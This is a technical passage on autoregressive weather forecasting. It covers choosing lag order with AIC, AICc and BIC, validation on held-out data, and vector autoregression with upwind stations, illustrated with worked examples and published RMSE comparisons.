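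Harlim and colleagues use the name Yule-Walker for a regression that most textbooks call least squares, which does not guarantee a stationary model. The standard AR function in the statistics program R adds to the confusion because it uses Yule-Walker by default. An author who reports an AR benchmark should therefore give the estimation formula or the software setting along with the number of lags.

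## Choosing the number of lags with the Akaike criterion

The Levinson-Durbin recursion gives an error variance for every number of lags. Adding a lag never raises this variance, so choosing the model with the smallest variance would favor the longest one. But part of that model's fit comes from chance patterns in the record that do not carry over to new data. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) corrects for this and estimates which number of lags will forecast new data best.

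### What the criterion estimates

Let $n$ be the number of one-step forecasts in the fit, and let $\sigma^2$ be the error variance that the best possible weights for $p$ lags would give. The forecaster has only estimates of those weights. They adapt to the random errors of this particular record, so the error variance on the record averages about $\sigma^2(1-p/n)$. On new data the same weights are slightly wrong, and the error variance averages about $\sigma^2(1+p/n)$. The ratio of the two is

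$$\frac{1+p/n}{1-p/n}\approx 1+\frac{2p}{n}$$

Taking logarithms and multiplying by $n$ turns this ratio into $2p$, which gives the working form of the criterion:

$$\text{AIC}(p) = n\ln\hat\sigma_p^2 + 2p$$

Here $\hat\sigma_p^2$ is the error variance of the fitted model on the record used to fit it. The forecaster calculates the score for each number of lags and chooses the number with the lowest score.

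The example station had autocorrelations of 0.90 and 0.78, which led to an AR(2) model with a small negative second weight. Suppose that these figures come from 1,000 hours, about six weeks, and that the partial autocorrelation at lag 3 is 0.03:

| Lags | Error variance (share of $s^2$) | $n\ln\hat\sigma_p^2$ | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0000 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 0.1900 | −1660.7 | −1658.7 |
| 2 | 0.1853 | −1686.0 | −1682.0 |
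| 3 | 0.1851 | −1686.9 | −1680.9 |

Adding a third lag improves the fit by 0.9 but raises the penalty by 2, so AIC rises by 1.1 and the forecaster keeps two lags.

Only the differences between AIC values are meaningful. Expressing squared errors in °C² instead of as shares of $s^2$ would raise every row by 2,197. Dividing a difference by $n$ gives the expected relative change in squared error on new data. Going from one lag to two lowers AIC by 23, so the squared error should fall by about 2.3%.

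The criterion grew out of a narrower one. In the 1960s, statisticians chose the number of lags with a series of significance tests. Akaike (1969), in *Fitting Autoregressive Models for Prediction*, objected that it was very hard to set reasonable significance levels for such tests. He proposed to estimate directly the squared error that a fitted model would have on another record of the same process, and called this the final prediction error:

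$$\text{FPE}(p) = \hat\sigma_p^2\,\frac{n+p+1}{n-p-1}$$

The extra 1 allows for estimating the mean. For the example station, the values for one, two and three lags are 0.1908, 0.1864 and 0.1866, so two lags again give the lowest value. Akaike tried the method on three real series of just over 500 values each, allowing up to 44 lags, and got models with 15, 13 and 5 lags.

In a 1974 paper he defined the general criterion as minus twice the logarithm of the maximum likelihood plus twice the number of parameters. It works for any model that gives the data a probability, and for an autoregression with normal errors it reduces to the form above, up to a constant. Shibata (1989), in *Statistical Aspects of Model Selection*, derives it from the Kullback-Leibler information, which measures how much worse the fitted distribution describes new data than the true one does. One term in that measure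 depends only on the unknown true distribution, so it is the same for every model and drops out of the comparison. Half of the penalty corrects for the model fitting the old record too closely, and the other half accounts for the error that slightly wrong weights cause on new data.

### The procedure

The search needs a maximum order, which Akaike advised setting high enough not to exclude the efficient model. For hourly anomalies without a daily cycle, 48 lags is usually ample. If the criterion is lowest at the limit, the limit is too low. However, Broersen (2000), in *Finite Sample Criteria for Autoregressive Order Selection*, found that once the limit exceeds about a tenth of the number of readings, the chosen order starts to depend on the limit and is often close to it. The problem is mild with Yule-Walker estimates and worse with Burg's method and least squares.

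**AIC scores are comparable only if every order is fitted to the same data points.** A model with $p$ lags cannot forecast the first $p$ readings of a record, so a least-squares fit that uses every available case loses one case for each added lag. At the example station, with a standard deviation of 3 °C, the error variance is 1.67 °C² and its logarithm is 0.51. Losing a case therefore lowers $n\ln\hat\sigma_p^2$ by 0.51 even if the forecasts are no better. In tenths of a degree, the error variance is 167 and its logarithm is 5.1. A useless lag would then lower this term by 5.1 and raise the penalty by only 2, so AIC would keep falling up to the maximum order, and the chosen number of lags would depend on the unit of temperature.

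Dividing the score by the number of cases fixes the problem with units, but the models are still scored on different hours. Suppose a front passes in the third hour of the record and causes an error of 4 °C. Only the two-lag model has to forecast that hour, which gives the three-lag model an advantage of about 16/1.67 − 1 = 8.6 points, over four times the penalty for a lag.

The remedy is to start every fit at reading $p_{\max}+1$, so that $n=N-p_{\max}$ for all orders, as in *Bridging AIC and BIC* (Ding, Tarokh and Yang, 2015). Where the record has gaps, the forecaster should drop a case from every fit if any of its $p_{\max}$ earlier values is missing. Once the order is chosen, the final fit can use all the cases. The Yule-Walker recursion doesn't need this adjustment on a complete record, because every order uses the same autocorrelations and $n$ is $N$.

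The Akaike criterion (AIC) selects the order with the lowest score among all those tried, which may not be the first local minimum. The Hamburg temperatures had partial autocorrelations of 0.844, 0.065, 0.256 and 0.110 at lags one to four. With 200 readings, adding the second lag raises AIC by 1.2, the third lowers it by about 12 and the fourth lowers it by 0.4. A forecaster who stopped at the first rise would keep one lag, but four lags give the lowest score.

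The chosen model can be checked by inspecting its residuals, which are its one-step errors. If the model has captured the linear dependence on past values, the residuals are uncorrelated. With 1,000 hours of uncorrelated residuals, about 95% of the sample autocorrelations fall within $\pm 2/\sqrt{n}=\pm 0.063$. Two or three of 48 will therefore typically fall outside this range by chance, and the largest will typically be near 0.08. Several values outside the range at the first few lags suggest that the model has too few lags. A peak at 24 hours is a common sign of a leftover daily cycle.

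Forecasters can run this procedure on many series without looking at each one. *Short Term Load Forecasts of Low Voltage Demand* (Haben, Giasemidis and colleagues, 2018) forecasts hourly electricity demand on 100 local feeders in an English town up to four days ahead. The paper removes the weekly and yearly cycles, chooses the lags with AIC and estimates the weights with Burg's method. The average percentage error was 14.6%, compared with 15.7% for the average of the same hour in the last four weeks. None of the paper's other methods, including exponential smoothing and kernel density estimates, did better.

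### When one more lag pays

The partial autocorrelation shows directly whether a lag is worth its penalty. Adding a lag with partial autocorrelation $k$ multiplies the error variance by $1-k^2$, so AIC changes by

$$n\ln(1-k^2)+2\approx -nk^2+2$$

This is negative when $|k|>\sqrt{2/n}$. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz proposed in 1978, uses a penalty of $\ln n$ per lag instead of 2:

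$$\text{BIC}(p)=n\ln\hat\sigma_p^2+p\ln n$$

The same steps give a threshold of $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$.

| Hours in the record | AIC threshold | BIC threshold | Cut in squared error from a lag at the AIC threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.045 | 0.083 | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.030 | 0.02% |
| 100,000 | 0.0045 | 0.011 | 0.002% |

In a record of 100,000 hours, or about eleven years, AIC accepts a lag if it reduces the squared error by more than one part in 50,000. Real weather has many such lags, because slow processes keep current readings weakly correlated with those from a day or two ago, so AIC chooses longer models when the record is longer. The electricity prices that Ziel and colleagues modelled covered seven years, or about 61,000 hours, which lowers the AIC threshold for a partial autocorrelation to about 0.006. This low threshold and the weekly cycle help to explain their very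 long models.

An invented station shows how little the last lags add. Its temperature anomaly is the sum of two equally variable parts, a local one that shrinks by 20% each hour and one from the large-scale air mass that shrinks by only 1%. The autocorrelation at lag $k$ is then $(0.8^k+0.99^k)/2$. The partial autocorrelations after the first lag are small and fade slowly, from 0.045 at lag 2 to 0.0045 at lag 47. The table gives the order that each criterion selects if the estimated autocorrelations are exactly right, and the RMSE for a standard deviation of 3 °C, with twelve-hour forecasts by iteration:

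| Criterion and record | Lags | RMSE, 1 hour (°C) | RMSE, 12 hours (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIC, 1,000 hours | 1 | 1.338 | 2.71 |
| AIC, 1,000 hours | 2 | 1.337 | 2.69 |
| BIC, 100,000 hours | 29 | 1.326 | 2.52 |
| AIC, 100,000 hours | 47 | 1.325 | 2.51 |

With the long record, AIC selects 18 more lags than BIC and lowers the one-hour RMSE by 0.001 °C. Going from 1 lag to 47 lowers the RMSE by only 0.013 °C at one hour but by 0.20 °C at twelve hours, because a model with many lags can separate a lasting warm air mass from a brief local warm spell. A forecaster who needs only the next hour can therefore cut a long model down to a few lags, but should check the longer lead times first.

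AIC is usually lowest with few lags when the record is short and the time step is small. Anwar and Mahmood (2014), in *Enhanced Estimation of Autoregressive Wind Power Prediction Model*, used five-minute output from an Australian wind farm, with about 2,000 values in a week. They tried up to ten lags, and AIC was lowest at two for each of four standard methods of estimating the weights.

### How often AIC picks too many lags

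If the true model has a finite order, lags beyond that order are useless, but estimation errors still give each one a small estimated partial autocorrelation $k$. The resulting improvement in fit, $nk^2$, behaves like the square of a standard normal number, so it exceeds the penalty of 2 with a probability of 15.7%. The criterion can also add several useless lags together. The combined improvement from two exceeds their penalty of 4 with a probability of 13.5%, and that from three exceeds their penalty of 6 with a probability of 11.2%.

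In 1976 Shibata worked out the resulting distribution of the selected order. In a long record, AIC almost never selects too few lags, but the chance of too many stays fixed however long the record gets. Write $\chi^2_k$ for the sum of $k$ squared standard normal numbers. If the maximum order is generous, the probability of selecting exactly the true order is

$$\exp\left(-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k}\,P(\chi^2_k>2k)\right)\approx 0.71$$

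AIC selects too many lags in about 29% of long records. Woodroofe (1982) found in *On Model Selection and the ARC Sine Laws* that it selects about one lag too many on average, even in large samples.

This has little effect on forecast accuracy. Including one useless weight chosen in advance would raise the squared error by a fraction $1/n$. The useless weights that AIC selects are unusually large by chance, so selecting lags with AIC raises the squared error by more, about $2.6/n$ on average. With 1,000 hours that is 0.26%, or less than 0.002 °C on an RMSE of 1.3 °C.

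Short records are more dangerous, because the approximation behind the penalty of 2 fails when $p$ is a sizeable fraction of $n$. Hurvich and Tsai (1989) derived a corrected criterion, AICc:

$$\text{AICc}(p)=n\ln\hat\sigma_p^2+\frac{2(p+1)\,n}{n-p-2}$$

With 50 readings, the AICc penalty rises by 2.3 for the second lag, 3.5 for the eleventh and 6.5 for the twenty-first. With 1,000 readings, it rises by 2.01 for the second lag. AICc and AIC then give nearly the same answer, so a forecaster loses nothing by always using AICc.

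In Broersen's simulations with 100 readings, the error variance varied much more from record to record for long models than for short ones, and was occasionally extremely low by chance. The correction in AICc suits Burg's method but not the other estimation methods he tested. He recommended a penalty of 3 per lag as a compromise between choosing too many lags and too few, with a larger penalty at high orders in short records.

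### AIC or BIC

BIC is much stricter than AIC about adding lags, and increasingly so with longer records. According to Ding and colleagues, using AIC to decide whether to add one lag amounts to a significance test at the 15.7% level, whatever the length of the record. For BIC the level is 3.2% with 100 readings, 0.86% with 1,000 and 0.24% with 10,000. Because this level keeps falling, the probability that BIC finds the true order of a finite-order autoregressive series approaches 1 as the record grows. Shibata's result shows that the same is not true of AIC.

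The case for AIC assumes that the true process has no finite order. Under that assumption, Shibata (1980) proved in *Asymptotically Efficient Selection of the Order of the Model for Estimating Parameters* that the order with the lowest AIC-type score achieves, in the limit of a long record, the smallest prediction error possible for any order chosen from the data. His 1989 review adds that no penalty other than 2 per parameter always does so.

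His proof assumed that the random errors were independent and normally distributed, and that the forecasts were tested on a separate record of the same process. Weather forecasting breaks both assumptions, because large errors come in bursts when fronts pass and the forecaster extends the same record used to estimate the weights. Later work has removed both restrictions. Ing and Wei, in *Order Selection for Same-Realization Predictions in Autoregressive Processes*, showed that AIC remains efficient for forecasts of the same series. Jirak and Köstenberger (2024), in *Sharp oracle inequalities and universality of the AIC and FPE*, proved the result for a very wide class of stationary series, including ones whose random errors are not independent. Their result still requires the true order to be infinite, and they note that BIC is optimal rather than AIC when it is finite.

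So the dispute depends on whether a weather series has a finite order, and it almost certainly does not. Even if an anomaly follows an AR(1) process perfectly, the series measured by a noisy sensor has no finite autoregressive order. In the earlier example of sensor noise, the first four partial autocorrelations are 0.855, 0.143, 0.024 and 0.004, and they never reach zero. Shibata argues that finding the correct order matters only when the true system is known to be quite simple.

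BIC can increase forecast error by leaving out many lags that each help a little. Suppose that ten successive lags each have a true partial autocorrelation of 0.07 in a record of 1,000 hours. Together they would cut the squared error by 4.8%, while the error from estimating ten more weights would add about 1%. Each lag improves the fit term by 5.9 on average, which is more than the AIC penalty of 2 but less than the BIC penalty of 6.9. On average, AIC would therefore be lower with the ten lags, and BIC would be lower without them.

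A forecaster can also check whether the BIC order changes with the length of the record. Ding and colleagues describe a method, published by Ing in 2007, that runs a BIC-like criterion on part of the record and on all of it. If both runs choose the same order, a finite order is plausible and BIC is the better choice. If the order grows with the longer record, as it does from 1 lag to 29 at the invented station, AIC is the better choice. Ding and colleagues propose a single formula for both situations, in which lag $k$ adds $2p_{\max}/k$ to the score. With a maximum of six lags, the second lag adds 6 and the sixth adds 2, so the test is stricter for early lags than for late ones.

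For a benchmark of one series, the choice of criterion rarely changes the error by more than about one percent at short lead times. It matters more for several series at once, where each lag adds many weights, and the next section includes a weather data set on which the two criteria disagree. For a single series, AIC is the better default because the purpose is to forecast, and a benchmark that is too weak makes the new model look better than it is.

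### Choosing by error on held-out data

Both criteria estimate the error on new data from the readings used in the fit. The forecaster can instead measure that error on held-out data, meaning readings not used in the fit. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes two versions. In the first, the forecaster moves through the record, fitting each order to the readings so far and forecasting the next ones, then refits the best order to the whole record. In the second, the forecaster chooses the order on one part of the record and estimates the weights on the rest.

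Choosing the number of lags by held-out error requires no theory about penalties, but Broersen points out that setting readings aside makes the weights less accurate. Broersen adds that the best number of lags often depends on the length of the record, so the best number for half the record may be too small for all of it.

The held-out comparison is also noisy. If a lag cuts the one-step squared error by a fraction $\delta$, the average difference in squared error between the two models over $m$ forecasts is about $\sqrt{\delta m}/2$ times its own standard error. For a partial autocorrelation of 0.05, $\delta$ is 0.0025, and the difference reaches two standard errors only after 6,400 hours, or nearly nine months. AIC accepts the same lag on average with a record of only 400 hours, because estimation error adds to the measured improvement in fit. This standard of proof is lower, but it is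 appropriate because the forecaster has to choose a number of lags anyway.

The strong argument for using held-out data is that AIC and BIC are based on errors one step ahead, and the best order for forecasting one hour ahead need not be the best for twelve. At the invented station with 1,000 hours of data, AIC selects two lags, and iterating that model for twelve hours gives an RMSE of 2.69 °C. The mixture of persistence and climatology, whose single weight of 0.478 comes from the twelve-hour autocorrelation, has an RMSE of 2.64 °C. AIC alone would not show that the mixture is more accurate, but held-out errors at twelve hours would if the held-out period is long enough.

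AIC is a sensible way to choose the number of lags for lead times of one or two steps. For longer lead times, the forecaster can compare the held-out errors of a few orders, such as 1, 2, 6, 24 and the AIC choice, at the lead time being forecast, and use the smallest order whose error is close to the lowest. The held-out readings, like the data for the climatology, must come from before the test period.

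Forecasters need to report the benchmark's selected order and maximum order along with the criterion, whichever method they use. At the invented station with eleven years of data, "AR with AIC" means 47 lags if the maximum is 48, and 24 lags if the maximum is 24.

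## Adding other variables and stations: vector autoregression

Older readings from the same thermometer add little to a short-range forecast. At the invented station in the previous section, increasing the number of lags from 1 to 47 lowered the one-hour RMSE by 0.013 °C. A larger gain has to come from other instruments, which can measure another quantity, such as air pressure, at the same station, or temperature at a station that the weather reaches earlier. A vector autoregressive model (VAR) includes these measurements as extra series, each with its own weights.

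The Hamburg temperatures suggest how much other variables can add. Six hours ahead, forecasts from four lags of temperature alone have an RMSE of about 2.0 °C, compared with 1.7 °C for Raible and colleagues' regression on twelve predictors.

### The matrix Yule-Walker equations

With $K$ series, $\mathbf{x}_t$ is a column of $K$ anomalies and the model is

$$\mathbf{x}_t = \mathbf{A}_1 \mathbf{x}_{t-1} + \dots + \mathbf{A}_p \mathbf{x}_{t-p} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_t$$

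The entry in row $i$, column $j$ of $\mathbf{A}_k$ is the weight on the value of series $j$ from $k$ steps earlier in the forecast of series $i$. The random errors have covariance matrix $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$, whose diagonal entries are the one-step error variances of each series.

The autocorrelations become matrices too. Let $\boldsymbol{\Gamma}_k = \langle \mathbf{x}_t \mathbf{x}_{t-k}^\top\rangle$, so that row $i$, column $j$ is the average product of series $i$ with series $j$ from $k$ steps earlier. Multiplying the model by $\mathbf{x}_{t-k}^\top$ and averaging, as for a single series, gives

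$$\boldsymbol{\Gamma}_k = \mathbf{A}_1\boldsymbol{\Gamma}_{k-1} + \dots + \mathbf{A}_p\boldsymbol{\Gamma}_{k-p}, \qquad k=1,\dots,p$$

$$\boldsymbol{\Sigma} = \boldsymbol{\Gamma}_0 - \mathbf{A}_1\boldsymbol{\Gamma}_1^\top - \dots - \mathbf{A}_p\boldsymbol{\Gamma}_p^\top$$

With one lag, the solution is $\mathbf{A}_1 = \boldsymbol{\Gamma}_1\boldsymbol{\Gamma}_0^{-1}$. For negative lags, $\boldsymbol{\Gamma}_{-k}$ is the transpose of $\boldsymbol{\Gamma}_k$, which usually differs from $\boldsymbol{\Gamma}_k$. For example, if weather moves from west to east, the western station's current reading is more useful for predicting the eastern station's next hour than the other way round.

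### An upwind station

Take two stations with hourly temperature anomalies, each with a standard deviation of 3 °C and a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.90. Their readings at the same hour have a correlation of 0.70. The downwind anomaly has a correlation of 0.78 with the upwind anomaly an hour earlier, but the upwind anomaly has a correlation of only 0.63 with the downwind anomaly an hour earlier. With the downwind station in the first row and column, and in units of the variance,

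$$\boldsymbol{\Gamma}_0 = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.70\\ 0.70 & 1\end{pmatrix} \qquad \boldsymbol{\Gamma}_1 = \begin{pmatrix}0.90 & 0.78\\ 0.63 & 0.90\end{pmatrix}$$

Let $a$ be the weight of the downwind station's own last value in its forecast, and $b$ the weight of the upwind station's last value. The equations are

$$a + 0.70\,b = 0.90$$
$$0.70\,a + b = 0.78$$

Subtracting 0.70 times the upper equation from the lower one leaves $0.51\,b = 0.15$, so $b=0.294$ and $a=0.694$. The same steps for the upwind station give a weight of 0.90 on its own last value and zero on the downwind station's:

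$$\mathbf{A}_1 = \begin{pmatrix}0.694 & 0.294\\ 0 & 0.90\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the downwind station is now 4 °C warmer than usual. An AR(1) model forecasts an anomaly of +3.6 °C for the next hour, whatever is happening elsewhere. The VAR forecasts +4.0 °C if the upwind station's anomaly is also +4 °C, but +2.5 °C if cold air has already brought the upwind anomaly down to −1 °C.

The VAR's one-step error variance is 0.146 of $s^2$, the variance of the anomalies, against 0.190 for the AR(1) model. That is a cut of 23%. More lags would not help the single-series model here, because the downwind station's own autocorrelations are exactly $0.9^k$, and its partial autocorrelations after the first lag are therefore zero. The whole gain comes from the upwind thermometer. The table gives the RMSE at the downwind station in °C:

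| Hours ahead | Persistence | AR(1) | VAR(1) | Weight on own reading | Weight on upwind reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.34 | 1.31 | 1.15 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 1.85 | 1.76 | 1.44 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 2.21 | 2.05 | 1.66 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 2.90 | 2.54 | 2.19 | 0.11 | 0.60 |

By three hours ahead, the upwind reading matters more than the station's own, and the VAR's RMSE is 19% lower than the AR(1) model's. At six hours it is 14% lower. Iterating the VAR also requires forecasting the upwind station, even if nobody needs that forecast.

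### The stability condition

Iterated forecasts make sense only if they decay towards the average. With one lag, they do if every eigenvalue of $\mathbf{A}_1$ is smaller than 1 in absolute value. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a fixed combination of the anomalies is multiplied at each step. In the example, the eigenvalues are the diagonal entries, 0.694 and 0.90, because one off-diagonal weight is zero.

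Individual weights can be a misleading guide to whether a forecast anomaly grows or fades. Suppose two stations each have a weight of 0.9 on their own last value and 0.2 on the other's. All the weights are below 1, but the eigenvalues are 1.1 and 0.7. If both stations are 1 °C warmer than usual, the forecast anomaly grows by 10% an hour and reaches 3.1 °C after twelve hours. A model can also be stable with a weight above 1. *Scalable estimation of VARMA models* (Paulin and Elvira, 2026) gives an example with weights of 0.5 on the diagonal and a cross weight of 2. An anomaly of 1 °C in the second series raises the forecast for the first by 2 °C for two steps, and then the effect fades.

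For $p$ lags, the forecaster stacks the last $p$ columns of anomalies into one long column. The model then has a single lag and a single large matrix, the companion matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\mathbf{A}_1 & \mathbf{A}_2 & \cdots & \mathbf{A}_p\\ \mathbf{I} & \mathbf{0} & \cdots & \mathbf{0}\\ \vdots & \ddots & & \vdots\\ \mathbf{0} & \cdots & \mathbf{I} & \mathbf{0}\end{pmatrix}$$

The lower rows of the companion matrix copy earlier values down the stack. The VAR is stable if all the matrix's eigenvalues are below 1 in absolute value.

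### Whittle's recursion, least squares and ARfit

**Whittle's recursion** solves the matrix Yule-Walker equations by adding one lag at a time. The statistician Peter Whittle published it in 1963 as the version of the Levinson-Durbin recursion for several series. For a single series, one set of weights serves both directions in time. Two stations don't have this symmetry, because the station that leads in forward time lags in backward time. The recursion therefore carries backward weights $\mathbf{B}$ alongside the forward weights $\mathbf{A}$, with error covariances $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^b$ and $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^f$ that both start at $\boldsymbol{\Gamma}_0$. For $m=1,\dots,p$:

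1. Calculate what the lag $m$ covariance contains beyond the present model: $\mathbf{D}_m = \boldsymbol{\Gamma}_m - \sum_{j=1}^{m-1}\mathbf{A}_{m-1,j}\boldsymbol{\Gamma}_{m-j}$.
2. Set the new weights: $\mathbf{A}_{m,m} = \mathbf{D}_m(\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^b_{m-1})^{-1}$ and $\mathbf{B}_{m,m} = \mathbf{D}_m^\top(\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^f_{m-1})^{-1}$.
3. Correct the old ones: $\mathbf{A}_{m,j} = \mathbf{A}_{m-1,j} - \mathbf{A}_{m,m}\mathbf{B}_{m-1,m-j}$ and $\mathbf{B}_{m,j} = \mathbf{B}_{m-1,j} - \mathbf{B}_{m,m}\mathbf{A}_{m-1,m-j}$.
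4. Reduce the error covariances: $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^f_m = (\mathbf{I}-\mathbf{A}_{m,m}\mathbf{B}_{m,m})\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^f_{m-1}$ and $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^b_m = (\mathbf{I}-\mathbf{B}_{m,m}\mathbf{A}_{m,m})\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^b_{m-1}$.

If the covariances come from a complete record and each sum is divided by $N$, the fitted model is always stable. But the recursion needs every lag from 1 to $p$. A model with lags 1 to 24, 48 and 72 breaks the pattern the recursion relies on, so the forecaster has to solve the equations by ordinary elimination.

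**Least squares** works with skipped lags. All the equations in a VAR have the same $Kp$ predictors, so fitting each equation separately gives the same weights as fitting them all together, even if the errors of different series are correlated. The forecaster needs to factorise the predictor matrix only once. Liu and colleagues fitted their model one series at a time because the whole system of 183 series at 140,256 hours had more than 25 million equations. As with a single series, least squares avoids the Yule-Walker bias but does not guarantee stability.

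*Estimation of parameters and eigenmodes of multivariate autoregressive models* (Neumaier and Schneider, 2001) presents ARfit, a stepwise least-squares program for geophysical data, designed for studying oscillations in systems such as the ocean and atmosphere. According to its documentation (Netlib, 2001), the program factorises the data matrix once, at the maximum order, and uses the result to compute approximate scores for all smaller orders. It leaves out the same early readings for every order so that the scores are comparable, and picks the order with Schwarz's criterion (BIC) unless the user asks for Akaike's final prediction error. It then tests whether the residuals are uncorrelated. Working on the data matrix directly loses less numerical precision than working on covariances, which matters when neighboring stations have nearly identical readings.

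ARfit also calculates the eigenmodes, which are combinations of the series that each decay at their own rate. The damping time for eigenvalue $\lambda$ is $-1/\ln|\lambda|$. For the two stations above, the damping times are 9.5 and 2.7 hours. A forecaster needs only the weights, but a damping time of several weeks in hourly anomalies suggests that a seasonal cycle is still in the data. Barbosa's *mAr.est* is a similar function for R.

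For a few stations and a year of hourly data, all three methods give practically the same forecasts. ARfit is the most convenient for a small system because it also chooses the order and checks the residuals.

### A million coefficients

A VAR with $K$ series has $K$ weights per lag in each equation and $K^2$ per lag in total. Liu and colleagues' model has 183 series and 30 lags, so it has 183 × 30 = 5,490 weights per equation and 1,004,670 in total.

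Estimating $k$ weights from $n$ cases raises the expected squared error on new data by a fraction $k/(n-k-1)$ if the predictors are normally distributed. With 5,490 weights and 16 years of hourly data, the increase is 4.1%, so including the other 182 series is worthwhile only if they reduce the squared error by more than that. For a single-series model with the same 30 lags, the increase is only 0.02%. With one year of data, the large model's squared error would rise by 168%, and it would probably be less accurate than persistence at short lead times.

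The Akaike criterion accounts for this cost. For a VAR fitted to $T$ time steps, its usual form is

$$\text{AIC}(p) = \ln|\hat{\boldsymbol{\Sigma}}_p| + \frac{2pK^2}{T}$$

The determinant $|\hat{\boldsymbol{\Sigma}}_p|$ replaces the single error variance. If the errors of the series are uncorrelated, it is the product of their variances. Multiplying the criterion by $T$ puts it on the scale of the earlier formula, and replacing the 2 by $\ln T$ gives BIC.

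Adding a lag raises the AIC penalty by $2K^2/T$, so the lag must cut the average error variance of the $K$ series by more than a fraction $2K/T$ to lower the AIC. With 140,256 hours, that is 0.0014% for a single series and 0.26% for 183 series. BIC requires a cut of 1.5% for 183 series. The two criteria can therefore differ much more for a VAR than for a single series. In *High Dimensional Forecasting via Interpretable Vector Autoregression*, Nicholson, Wilms and colleagues (2018) cite earlier work in which AIC tended to choose too many lags in short records and BIC far too few. They also object to giving every series the same number of lags.

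Liu and colleagues could not afford to compare lag sets on the full model, so they used models of one city at a time, with three series and two years of hourly data. The table gives their scores for Los Angeles as differences from the lowest value in each column:

| Lags (hours) | Weights per equation | AIC above lowest | BIC above lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–24 | 72 | 2,148 | 446 |
| 1–48 | 144 | 514 | 491 |
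| 1–72 | 216 | 180 | 1,835 |
| 1–96 | 288 | 76 | 3,409 |
| 1–120 | 360 | 0 | 5,012 |
| 1–168 | 504 | 157 | 8,526 |
| 1–24, 48, 72, 96, 120, 144, 168 | 90 | 1,283 | 0 |

Using all lags up to 120 hours gives the best AIC, while a set of 30 lags gives the best BIC. Liu and colleagues chose the 30-lag set because it also had the best BIC at the other locations. The AIC difference of 1,283 over 17,520 hours corresponds to about 2.4% of the squared error of each variable, so the 30-lag set is not clearly the better forecaster for Los Angeles alone. The choice was sensible for the national model, because with all 120 lags each equation would have 21,960 weights, and estimation error alone would add about 19% to the squared error.

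The lags at multiples of 24 hours probably have little to do with travelling weather. In trials on pairs of series, Liu and colleagues found lag 1 and the multiples of 24 hours significant for most pairs, however far apart the cities were. A daily cycle that the sines and cosines did not fully remove would have this effect.

### Sixty-one American cities

The model forecasts temperature, wind speed and solar radiation at 61 cities up to six hours ahead. Liu and colleagues fitted it to 1991–2006 and tested it on 2007 and 2008. The temperatures and winds are observations, but nearly all the radiation values come from a satellite-based model. These are the average RMSEs over the 61 cities, in kelvin, metres per second and watts per square metre:

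| Hours ahead | Temperature: VAR | Persistence | Wind: VAR | Persistence | Solar: VAR | Persistence | Clearness persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.40 | 1.38 | 1.55 | 100 | 152 | 109 |
| 2 | 1.34 | 2.41 | 1.58 | 1.87 | 118 | 245 | 144 |
| 3 | 1.65 | 3.34 | 1.70 | 2.13 | 128 | 332 | 187 |
| 6 | 2.25 | 5.59 | 1.90 | 2.67 | 141 | 525 | 330 |

For temperature one hour ahead, the MAE was 0.68 K, against 0.99 K for persistence. Liu and colleagues report improvements in MAE over persistence ranging from 6% for wind at one hour to 80% for solar radiation at six hours.

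Most of the large figures come from the reference, literal persistence, which ignores the daily cycle. With a daily temperature wave of amplitude 5 °C, as at the July station used earlier, literal persistence has an RMSE of 0.9 °C at one hour and 5.0 °C at six hours even if the weather never changes. The measured RMSE at six hours, 5.59 K, is not much higher. A table of average temperatures for each hour would remove most of that error without any autoregression.

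For solar radiation, Liu and colleagues also tested clearness persistence, a reference that accounts for the sun's changing position. It is close to clear-sky persistence but scales the last reading by the radiation at the top of the atmosphere. At one hour, the VAR's RMSE skill score is 0.34 against literal persistence but only 0.08 against clearness persistence. At six hours, it is 0.57 against clearness persistence, but that reference is very weak so far ahead. Its RMSE of 330 is larger than the standard deviation of the raw readings, day and night together, at all six cities for which the paper lists that standard deviation. A likely reason is that the ratio of measured to top-of-atmosphere radiation is unreliable just after sunrise.

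Wind has a weaker daily cycle, so its scores are more informative. The standard deviation of wind speed at the six listed cities averages about 2.5 metres per second. The mixture of persistence and climatology would have an RMSE of roughly 1.48 metres per second at one hour and 2.27 at six, based on that figure, the persistence errors and the formulas for persistence and the mixture. The VAR's skill would then be about 0.07 and 0.16 against the mixture, compared with 0.11 and 0.29 against persistence.

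Liu and colleagues did not run a separate AR model for each series, so their results don't show how much of the VAR's skill comes from the other 182 series and how much from the daily cycle and each series' own past. They instead compare the VAR with published errors of other methods at other places. A neural network for temperature had an MAE of 0.53 K at one hour and 1.77 K at six, against 0.68 K and 1.70 K for the VAR, but the sites and years differ. An AR run with 30 weights per equation would have shown how much the VAR's other million weights improve the forecasts.

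### Upwind stations at Stateline

Gneiting and colleagues ran both kinds of model on the same hours. For their two-hour wind forecasts at Vansycle, they also had readings from two other towers: Kennewick, 39 km to the northwest, and Goodnoe Hills, 146 km to the west. Wind speeds at Vansycle correlate most strongly with those at Goodnoe Hills two or three hours earlier, which makes Goodnoe Hills useful for a two-hour forecast.

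They compared the AR model for Vansycle alone with a VAR of the three towers with up to six lags and with a model that changes its weights with the wind direction at Goodnoe Hills. All three remove the daily cycle, though the last does so only in westerly winds. The VAR uses a procedure by de Luna and Genton that selects the predictors afresh for each forecast. These are the RMSEs for 2003 in metres per second:

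| Month | AR, Vansycle only | VAR, three towers | Weights depend on wind direction | Cut from AR to VAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 2.01 | 1.79 | 1.75 | 11% |
| June | 1.85 | 1.61 | 1.56 | 13% |
| July | 2.00 | 1.72 | 1.70 | 14% |
| August | 2.03 | 1.80 | 1.78 | 11% |
| September | 2.03 | 1.80 | 1.77 | 11% |
| October | 2.30 | 2.13 | 2.07 | 7% |
| November | 2.08 | 1.90 | 1.88 | 9% |

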